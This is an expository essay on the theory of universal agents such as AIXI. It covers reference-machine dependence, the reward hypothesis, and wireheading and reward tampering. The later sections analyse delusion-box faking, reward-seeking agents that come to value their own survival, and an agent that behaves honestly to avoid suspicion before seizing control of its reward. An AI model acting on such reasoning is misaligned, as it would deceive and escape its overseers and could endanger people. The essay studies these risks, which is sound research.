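While the agent obeys, the threat and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to every percept, so nothing the agent observes changes their shares of its belief. The threat's share stays at 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture's at ε/(1 + ε).

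If ε is 0.01 and all values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. It therefore expects at most 0.0099 from disobeying, even if the remaining hypotheses predict the maximum reward for ever. It obeys if it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. An agent that expects 0.02 from π will therefore follow π for as long as that expectation lasts, even if a single different action would bring a reward of 1 at every step.

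AIXI is calculating correctly here, but it never presses the other button, so it never finds out that the threat is empty. Solomonoff's predictor can't get stuck like this, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Hutter's remedy for short data in prediction, putting all scientific knowledge before the data, wouldn't help AIXI here, because more percepts can't separate two hypotheses that make the same predictions about everything an obedient agent sees.

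These effects occur even in very simple tasks. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead avoids this, because it can judge each guess separately and has nothing to lose by departing from π when it expects π's next guess to be wrong. Given a row of slot machines, an AIXI that looks further ahead can stay forever at any machine that pays something. *Universal Intelligence* listed such problems among those in which AIXI provably converges to optimal performance, but that claim can't hold for every reference machine.

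Leike and Hutter add a second construction for an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Their "indifference prior" comes from a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before passing them to the environment. Averaged over all scramblings, each sequence of actions has the same expected result, so every policy is optimal. The machine is contrived because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it stops working if the agent lives longer than m steps.

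### What happens to the score and to Pareto optimality

The Legg–Hutter score inherits the problem. Leike and Hutter use a version with discounted rewards, and prove three things about it:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score as close as you like to the lowest possible score on another.
- If you keep AIXI fixed, you can choose an examiner's machine on which AIXI scores almost 0 and some other policy almost 1. Most of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's own first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to permanent maximum reward.
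- Any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes within a hair of the top score on some machine.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

To prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, suppose some policy P is not. Then another policy Q does better than P in at least one computable environment and no worse in any other, so P and Q must act differently after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what P would do next and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable even if P isn't, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. P does better than Q in it, which contradicts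 the assumption. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

These results refute the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent in any sense that doesn't depend on the reference machine. They also leave the phrase "unbiased agent" from Hutter's first paper without support. Hutter had conceded in 2009 that there was still no convincing notion of optimality, and the 2015 paper rules out the candidates he had.

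Solomonoff's bounds on prediction still hold. AIXI still learns to predict the value of what it does, though not of what it avoids. An agent of the same kind converges to the best policy in fully observed worlds where no mistake is permanent, if its horizon keeps growing. AIXI also still maximises expected reward under its own prior, which is how Genewein and colleagues now state its optimality. The negative results concern specially chosen machines, so they don't show that AIXI would behave badly on an ordinary one, though no known theorem rules that out.

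### Asking for good behaviour in the long run

One reply is to drop the single score and require that the agent eventually does well in every environment. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best possible value and its own value, both measured from its present situation, shrinks to zero. The strong form requires this with probability 1, which no deterministic policy can achieve in all computable environments. The weak form requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. AIXI fails even the weak form because it stops exploring once exploration no longer seems worthwhile. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, follows AIXI but adds bursts of exploration, and it achieves the weak form on any reference machine.

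Thompson sampling achieves something similar through randomness. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one. It does this long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's performance and the best possible shrinks to zero, provided the true environment is in the countable class the agent considers.

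*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains why by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. In the first group, the best policy for the drawn environment is also nearly optimal in the real one. In the second, the predicted reward is higher than the real world can deliver, so the agent follows the policy, receives less than predicted and stops believing in that environment. In the third, the predicted reward is too low, and the agent discards these environments when it draws a better one and receives more reward than they predicted.

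This overcomes the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, each draw has about a 1 per cent chance of picking a hypothesis other than the threat, and that chance stays the same while the agent obeys because obedience never changes the hypotheses' shares of probability. Eventually the agent acts on a hypothesis that recommends disobedience, and one positive reward then rules out the threat permanently.

The drawback appears in worlds with real traps. In the earlier example, an agent has a safe action and a risky one, and an environment with 80 per cent of the weight ends all reward after a single risky step. AIXI always takes the safe action. Thompson sampling draws the other environment one time in five and then takes the risky action. The safe action teaches it nothing, so its chance of having taken the risky step after ten draws is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the trap is real, the agent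 then earns nothing for ever, but it counts as optimal because no policy could do better from that point. Leike and Hutter make the same complaint about BayesExp, which satisfies its criterion only by taking actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A stricter criterion is regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than time for Thompson sampling, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discount meets some further conditions. They give no convergence rate and think one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. So the guarantee holds for any choice of reference machine, but the time needed to converge still depends on that choice.

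### Looking for a natural reference machine

The other reply is to keep AIXI and forbid strange machines. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that rankings of agents can change with the machine, but expects the effect to be small for capable agents if the machines are simple. It suggests limiting the machine's number of states and symbols. Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines by ranking them by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he needed for the ranking doesn't exist.

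Another idea is to accept a machine only if a short program can translate in each direction between it and some ordinary machine. A machine with a simple dogma would still pass. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine needs at most about −log₂ ε extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. Translating in the other direction takes little more than the bits needed to describe ε and the policy. The rule also requires somebody to decide which machine is ordinary.

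Without a principled way to choose the reference machine, the choice is a convention. Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice, and suggest shaping the prior with as much data from interesting sources as possible. They also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a system in ours. Restricting the test to tasks of human interest would address this criticism, but AIXI would lose many of its guarantees, and the test would again depend on the human judgement that the measure was meant to avoid.

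### Powerful predictors can't be simple

AIXI can be defined in one line because it doesn't have to be computable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no computable agent is nearly as general and nearly as elegant. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The argument reuses the contrarian program that makes any computable predictor fail. This program consists of the predictor plus a few lines that reverse each guess, so the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor that succeeds on all sequences with complexity up to n bits must be complex enough that the sequence printed by its own contrarian program has complexity above n bits.

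One such predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and follows one that matches the data. It needs the number of these programs that print forever, so that it can determine when to stop waiting for the others. No general method can calculate this number, so the predictor must store it, which takes about n bits.

Beyond some level of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program is one of these predictors. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it names, so the predictor would have a short description after all. Legg estimates that this limit is on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 bytes. He extends both results to agents that learn from reward, since they also have to predict, and concludes that developing very general algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental.

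The theorem matters less for practical tasks than this suggests. Legg also shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. So only sequences that are practically impossible to generate require complex predictors. However, that short predictor is too slow to use, and the theorem does not establish how complex a fast one must be.

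### Two rival definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score may reflect the developer's work more than the system's intelligence. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Roughly, this is how far the system had to generalise, divided by the sum of the knowledge it started with and the experience it used.

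The Legg–Hutter measure partly accounts for this, because a slow learner loses reward while it learns, but it doesn't penalize an agent for what it knows at the start. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could store AIXI's actions for the first k steps and, if k is large enough, score almost as well as AIXI. Chollet would rate such a program very low. For his own measure, someone must choose the range of tasks, and he prefers tasks that assume only the basic knowledge all humans share. His measure also quantifies knowledge by program length, so it still depends on the choice of reference machine.

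Michael Timothy Bennett, a critic of AIXI, traces this problem to the idea of intelligent software. What a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is incomplete. He calls the separation of software from hardware "computational dualism", by analogy with mind-body dualism, and argues that it makes claims about AIXI's performance subjective. The dogmatic prior is an example, since the same equation produces a capable agent on one machine and a useless one on another.

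Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment and measures intelligence by how well it generalises. He replaces the preference for short hypotheses with a preference for weak ones, meaning those that rule out the least while still fitting the examples. He proves that no other rule for choosing hypotheses does at least as well on every task and better on one, but the proof assumes that all tasks in his framework are equally likely. His approach therefore avoids the dependence on program length but still relies on an assumption about the distribution of tasks.

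## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

AIXI and the Legg–Hutter score both represent a goal as a series of numbers whose total the agent tries to maximise. The assumption that every goal can be represented this way is called the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose can usefully be understood as an attempt to get the highest expected total of a scalar reward, where a scalar is a single number.

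*Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Sutton and a colleague, goes further and proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce all the abilities that people study as intelligence. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for each win and −1 for each loss. It developed openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Go is a simple environment, and the paper presents the extension to the natural world as a conjecture.

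The two claims are independent. *Reward is enough* requires only that some reward in a rich enough world produce the abilities, and Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities. If no reward could express a certain goal, an agent might still become intelligent by maximizing a different reward, but nobody could use reward to direct it to that goal.

### Several objectives and one number

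In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising a single number could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. But they object that most agents have several conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum can't represent every way of balancing them. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes that maximising a single number could produce those three abilities.

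Suppose a taxi company scores three driving styles on speed and safety. The first gets 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second gets 0 and 10, and the third gets 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, their weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the third style never has the highest total, whatever the weights. A company that judged each style by its lower score would choose the third.

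This rules out weighted sums of the two scores, but a different single-number reward would work. The company could wait until the end of the trip and give a reward equal to the smaller of the two scores. The third style would then receive 4, and the other two would receive 0.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that sees speed and safety separately can adapt at once when the company changes its priorities, while an agent that sees only the combined reward has to start again. This is a good argument against giving an agent only a reward. But AIXI also receives observations, which can report speed and safety separately, and it learns to predict those observations whatever it is rewarded for.

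Their third argument comes from biology. Pain needs an immediate response, but hunger can wait for hours or days, and animals have separate systems for the two. They conclude that no single signal could combine pain and hunger. This doesn't follow, because one number can depend on the current state of both.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state of the environment, the action taken there and sometimes the state that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through such a reward. She can state the task in three ways:

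- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be equally good and better than the rest
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a similar ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

For each of the three ways of stating a task, Abel and colleagues prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that captures it. Their main example, an environment with two states and two actions, works for all three.

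Suppose Bob drives from a depot to a customer and back, taking either the north road or the south road each way. Alice wants him to return by a different road from the one he took out. A Markov reward for this task consists of four numbers: D(N) and D(S) for leaving the depot by the north or south road, and C(N) and C(S) for leaving the customer by the north or south road. A discount factor γ above zero may apply to the second reward.

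If Bob went out by the north road, returning by the south road must be better:

D(N) + γC(S) > D(N) + γC(N), so C(S) > C(N).

If he went out by the south road, returning by the north road must be better:

D(S) + γC(N) > D(S) + γC(S), so C(N) > C(S).

No numbers satisfy both inequalities. Each policy here produces exactly one trajectory, so the contradiction applies whether Alice ranks policies or trajectories.

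Alice can still get Bob to make an acceptable delivery by paying him 1 for going out north and 1 for returning south. But if the north road is closed on his way out, he has to go out south, and he still earns 1 for returning south, even though that breaks her rule.

Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 sets at a time, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so this is weak evidence of how often they would face the problem in practice. If the environment is finite and known, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works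 in both. This is a difficulty for a universal agent, because its designer doesn't know its environment in advance.

Alice could repair Bob's reward by using several rewards or by adding memory to the state. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can capture any set of deterministic policies. This covers Bob's case, where Alice could count his trips on each road and require at least one on each. Alternatively, if the state recorded which road Bob took on the way out, she could give him a reward of 1 for returning by the other.

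### The preferences that a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, look for the exact conditions under which a reward can express a goal. They define a goal as a preference between lotteries, which assign probabilities to finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its lottery is always at least as good. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that the preference between two policies may switch back and forth for a long time before it settles.

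The first four conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates this axiom, because they neither prefer one to the other nor consider them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude such goals.

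Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A group can violate it even when every member's own preferences are consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of the pooled judgements favour the first answer over the second, two thirds the second over the third, and two thirds the third over the first. No reward can match these judgements, because it would have to score the first answer higher than itself.

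Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an average cost can violate it. Suppose Bob should deliver as fast as possible while keeping his chance of a fine to at most 10 per cent. A slow route with no risk is then better than a fast one with a 15 per cent risk. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether he makes the delivery at all. The fast plan's risk falls to 7.5 per cent, which is within the limit, so the fast plan is now better. The argument for independence is that Bob can't stick to this plan. If the toss results in a delivery, the fast route's risk is 15 per cent again, which is over the limit.

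Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Giving safety absolute priority over speed violates this. Let A be arriving early, B arriving late and C a crash. A mixture with any chance of a crash is worse than arriving late, and one with no chance of a crash is better, so no mixture is exactly as good. Vamplew and colleagues are right that a scalar can't represent this kind of priority. A large penalty only approximates it. If the penalty for a crash is a million times the gain from arriving early, the agent will still accept a crash risk below one in a million.

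Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when some function u gives each history a utility, and lotteries with higher expected utility are better. Bowling and colleagues turn this utility into a reward by paying the agent the change in utility at each step:

reward = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step).

When the agent adds up its rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the final utility minus the initial one. For Bob, u is 1 once he has gone out by one road and returned by another, and 0 otherwise. He earns 0 on the way out and 1 when he returns by the other road. Whoever calculates this reward has to remember the whole history, because the reward depends on all of it.

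A fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t before both. The difference between their utilities must then change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Bob's task violates this because returning south is better after going out north but worse after going out south. Multiplying a fixed difference by factors that are never negative can't change it from positive to negative. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold. The preference also determines the discount factor, which is γ(t).

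Bowling and colleagues describe this result as neither confirming nor refuting the reward hypothesis. People often violate the axioms, but they reply that people's behaviour can fall short of their goals. That reply works less well for a designer who deliberately limits risk, because the limit is then part of the goal.

### What AIXI still assumes

The Markov restriction doesn't apply to AIXI, because the programs in its mixture can calculate each reward from the whole history. One of them can therefore reward Bob for returning by the other road. Over a fixed lifetime, rewards calculated from the whole history can represent any goal that satisfies the first four axioms.

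AIXI still needs one number per step, so it can't fully represent goals that violate those axioms. For example, an investor might value the average return minus four times its variance. Bowling and colleagues attribute the trouble with such goals to the fifth axiom, and say that a richer state solves it. But the investor also violates independence. The investor prefers a certain return of 1 to a certain return of 0, and independence requires that preference to hold when each is mixed equally with another certain 0. Instead it reverses, because the first mixture is worth 0.5 − 4 · 0.25 = −0.5 and the second is still worth 0. Memory can help the agent find the investor's favourite policy, but no reward can reproduce the investor's whole ranking.

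AIXI also assumes that somebody chooses the horizon or discount and has the authority to set the rewards. Because the rewards arrive as percepts, AIXI would value the same rewards just as highly if it got them by tampering with the signal.

### Utilities over whole histories

An alternative is to build the goal into the agent as a utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an agent that gives every finite history a utility between 0 and 1, and treats AIXI as the case in which the utility comes from rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) develops a more general version, in which the agent maximises expected utility under the universal mixture and its percepts need not contain rewards.

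There are two ways to interpret the probability that goes missing when programs in the mixture stop printing percepts. One is that it is the agent's chance of dying, so the designer has to assign utilities to histories that end. The other is that the agent doesn't know what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility.

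The choice can reverse a decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a careful action always gives a reward of 1. A perilous action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before giving the reward. The rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| How the agent treats the end of the interaction | Always careful | Always perilous |
| --- | --- | --- |
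| As death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| As unknown, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| As death, after subtracting 2 from every reward | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent chooses the perilous action because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. If 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give no reward and the result would match the first row. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations agree whenever 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. In the third row, every careful step gives a reward of −1, while perilous steps and death both give 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid dying. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Jarryd Martin and others on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

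Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility as closely as one likes. This differs from the continuity axiom for preferences. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can claim a single reward of 1 − 1/t at any step t, it always gains by waiting one more step, like Hutter's immortal worker who never takes his holiday. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

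Over a fixed lifetime, a reward based on the whole history can express every preference that a utility function can, since the agent could receive each change in utility as a reward. The advantage of a utility function is that the agent evaluates its history by a rule in its own definition, without waiting for a signal from outside. But that history contains only actions and percepts, so a utility function meant to favor clean kitchens may instead favor camera images of clean kitchens. The designer also has to define the utility of every possible history before the agent starts, whereas a person who gives rewards can look at the kitchen before deciding on the reward.

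## What goes wrong when the agent can reach its reward signal or its own hardware

A reward has the same weakness as a utility function that ends up favouring camera images of clean kitchens rather than clean kitchens. An agent that acts in the physical world might alter the reward number it receives, or drop something heavy on the computer that runs it. AIXI's definition leaves out both possibilities because it assumes a boundary between the agent and the world, and another between the reward and the rest of the percept.

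### Where the boundaries enter the equation

AIXI's equation sums over programs that take the agent's actions as input and output percepts. None of these programs outputs an action, so no hypothesis describes a world that determines what the agent does next. The equation also maximizes over future actions, which assumes that the agent will still exist at every later step and still choose by the same formula. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

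Each reward in AIXI is one component of a percept, which the formula separates from the rest in the term (rₖ + … + rₘ). The program that prints the percept also prints the reward, and the formula adds up the rewards whatever caused them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the reward a person gives from the reward the agent receives. The person looks at the state s of the world and issues an inner reward ř = u(s). The agent receives r = d(ř), where d represents whatever happens to the signal on the way. The function d leaves the number unchanged if nobody interferes, but turns every ř into 1 if the agent rigs its sensor to report 1. AIXI maximises r, although the person wanted it to maximise ř. Algorithmic Common Intelligence, the model that continues examples of right action, is meant to work without separating out a reward.

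Getting reward by altering the signal is called wireheading. *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, compares agents that do this to the rats in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner. Those rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Reward hacking in today's trained models is a related fault.

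### The delusion box

The standard analysis of wireheading in universal agents is Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which a device sits between the agent and the world. Each action consists of an ordinary action and a short program that the device runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the device passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know about this "delusion box" in advance, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider the box's existence likely. They compare four agents that plan in the same way but differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

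| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Doesn't use it consistently |

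Let P be the reward-seeker's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 at every step, so the plan to use it is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P > 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ = 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists. If r̄ = 0.9, this threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

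The goal-seeker halves the value of its goal for each step of delay. If baking a cake takes ten steps, but three faked observations would count as a finished cake, then faking is worth at least P/2³ and baking at most 1/2¹⁰. The agent will therefore fake the cake once P exceeds 1/128. The prediction-seeker makes mistakes while it learns how the real world behaves, and it can avoid these mistakes by using a box that prints only zeros.

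The reward-seeker overwrites only one number and still observes everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker replace the observations themselves, so they no longer receive information about the world. All three agents behave as defined, but not as their designers wanted. Ring and Orseau call these results "arguments", not theorems, and *Model-based Utility Functions* also notes that they are not complete proofs. The argument about the reward-seeker needs little more than the inequality above, so I don't expect a more rigorous treatment to reverse its conclusion.

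Using the box has no downside as long as the agent can't die, so Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the environment can replace a reward-seeker with a "simpleton" program that makes the box output zeros. The reward-seeker's reward is then 1 as long as its code stays intact, so the ideal reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further, arguing that the mere prospect of tampering later gives an agent reason to preserve itself and deceive people now.

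The prediction-seeking agent has to look at the world to notice threats, but looking leads to prediction errors. Even an agent that seeks only to survive can go wrong. If an action seems to delete its code for one time step, the agent may never try that action again, and so never learn that the danger has passed.

### Knowledge as a goal, without any reward

The knowledge-seeking agent is a universal agent that needs no outside reward because its utility function is part of its definition. The utility of a history h is u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the prior probability of h, the total weight of all programs consistent with it. The agent counts this utility only at one step, a fixed number of steps ahead. To make ρ(h) small, it has to make observations that eliminate as much of the remaining weight as possible.

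Suppose the agent can either watch a process whose next ten bits are completely unpredictable to it, or have the box print ten zeros. Each unpredictable bit halves the total weight of the surviving programs, so ten bits leave 1/1,024 of that weight. The zeros eliminate no programs, because the agent programmed the box to print them. More generally, the agent can't learn from the box's output which of the many possible worlds with a box it lives in, so it has to look at the world behind the box.

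Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their argument covers an ideal version that already knows how its environment will respond, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box must not be able to produce random observations. Ten coin flips also leave 1/1,024 of the weight, so a box with a random number generator, or a television showing static, would satisfy this agent as well as any scientific discovery. One remedy is to give the agent probabilistic hypotheses and have it value only the expected change in their weights. It then stops valuing static once it is confident that what it sees is static.

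That remedy still gives people no way to assign the agent a task. The agent will study kitchens only if they are informative, and it has no reason to leave them clean. *Godseed* (2014) calls the goal of extracting information "rather ruthless", since curiosity has little to do with benevolence. The choice of reference machine also affects what the agent finds informative, because ρ comes from the agent's prior.

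### Would an advanced agent look for its own box?

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a device that made tampering easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box*. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give a general argument for this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. A reward carries information about something in the world, and the agent has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that it is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that.

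For the kitchen robot, the argument depends on these premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for its reward. It will consider both "reward follows the state of the kitchen" and "reward follows the number that arrives on the wire".
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out which explanation is right, and acts accordingly.
3. Its prior doesn't favour the kitchen explanation by an enormous margin.
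4. A test costs little, whichever explanation is true.
5. An agent with enough possible actions has some way to take lasting control of the wire.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can defeat the people who try to stop it.

The first four premises lead the agent to test its two explanations of reward. Every past reward fits both, because the agent has only ever learned about the kitchen from the number on the wire. The agent can test them by putting a 1 on the wire while the kitchen is dirty. The kitchen explanation predicts a reward of 0 and the wire explanation predicts 1, and the agent receives a 1.

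Some illustrative numbers show how much the third premise matters. Let p be the weight of the wire explanation, and suppose that honest cleaning earns 0.8 per step under either explanation. Over m steps, cleaning earns 0.8m. Testing first earns m if the wire explanation is right and 0.8(m − 1) if it is wrong, so testing is better when

p · m + (1 − p) · 0.8(m − 1) > 0.8m, or m > 4(1 − p)/p.

With p at one half, the agent runs the test when it has more than 4 steps left. The threshold rises to 36 steps with p at one tenth and 3,996 with p at one in a thousand. A preference for the intended explanation only delays the test unless it is very strong or the horizon is short.

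The fourth premise is easier to undermine. If people will switch the agent off when they catch it tampering, it could lose all future reward by running the test, and AIXI avoids traps like that. But this gives the agent a reason to wait until nobody can catch it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an AI that earns its reward honestly only to avoid suspicion before it takes control.

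Under the last two premises, tampering becomes catastrophic. An agent that controls its reward still gains from making that control more secure, which takes resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion as a competition for energy that would leave people none for growing food. In The Decoder, two researchers who co-wrote the paper say that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

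Critics mostly accept that an advanced agent could think of the wire explanation, but they reject the second premise's assumption that it would then pursue reward. A monk may refuse a drug that he knows would feel better than any meditation, because taking it would change what he cares about. Someone who loves video games may want high scores but not want to cheat. On this view, rewards shape an agent's goals during training without becoming the goal. Defenders reply that an agent that does well in many unfamiliar games has to use reward to learn what counts as success and then pursue that. Critics answer that a reward maximiser would cheat and so wouldn't really play well, which means that playing well differs from maximising reward. Some also object that the catastrophe requires more assumptions than the tampering does.

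The critics' objection is persuasive for trained systems, whose goals nobody wrote down, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. It is still unclear whether AIXI's prior gives the wire explanation enough weight and whether the test would look safe to AIXI. Both depend partly on the choice of reference machine.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss several proposed remedies and their concerns about each. These include myopia, which makes the agent care only about the near future, and quantilization, which makes it choose at random from the better actions in some ordinary range instead of taking the best one. Myopia might help because, by the inequality above, an agent with four or fewer steps left never runs the test, even at 50-50 odds. But such an agent also can't make useful long-term plans.

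### Utility over a learned model of the world

Another repair is to define utility over the state of the world instead of the agent's percepts. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that are uncertain about the right utility function and treat their experience as evidence about it. In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent infers a model of its environment from its history and calculates utility from that model.

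Suppose the kitchen robot's model contains one variable for the floor and another for the camera image. The model predicts that mopping will leave the floor clean with probability 0.9. It predicts that using a delusion box is certain to produce a clean image but will leave the floor clean with probability 0.05. If utility depends on the floor, the robot mops. It evaluates the box with its current model, so the false image it would see afterwards doesn't raise the box's expected utility.

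The agent could still tamper with its utility function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the function that calculates reward from tampering with that function's inputs. An agent that judges every possible future by its present utility function has little reason to replace that function. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard compares such an agent to a person who has a reason to refuse a wire in his brain because he values his health and his friends.

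He also acknowledges that the repair needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, but he argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways than wireheading anyway.

Finding the floor in the model is harder, because a learned model has no labels. The models in AIXI's mixture are arbitrary programs. One program may simulate a kitchen and a camera, while another calculates only the images, and the two may output the same percepts whatever the agent does. The agent then cannot tell from its observations which program is right, but only the first contains a floor to keep clean. Going back to rewards from a person would avoid this difficulty, but the agent could alter that signal.

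### The anvil problem and death

The boundary between the agent and the world creates a different danger, called the anvil problem. If a robot running AIXI finds an anvil hanging above its own computer, it might drop the anvil to see what happens, because nothing in AIXI's definition identifies that computer as what makes its choices.

AIXI can learn some caution. If small knocks make the camera flicker or bring low rewards, many of the programs that fit this history will predict worse effects from a heavy blow. But no program in the mixture can represent a blow that leaves the camera working and makes the computer choose "left" from then on. AIXI assumes that it will keep choosing the best action in every future it considers.

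The mixture does contain programs that stop printing percepts, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this as death. An agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. They define the probability of death after an action a and a history h as the part of the probability that the possible percepts don't account for:

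L(h, a) = 1 − Σ(e) ν(e | h, a).

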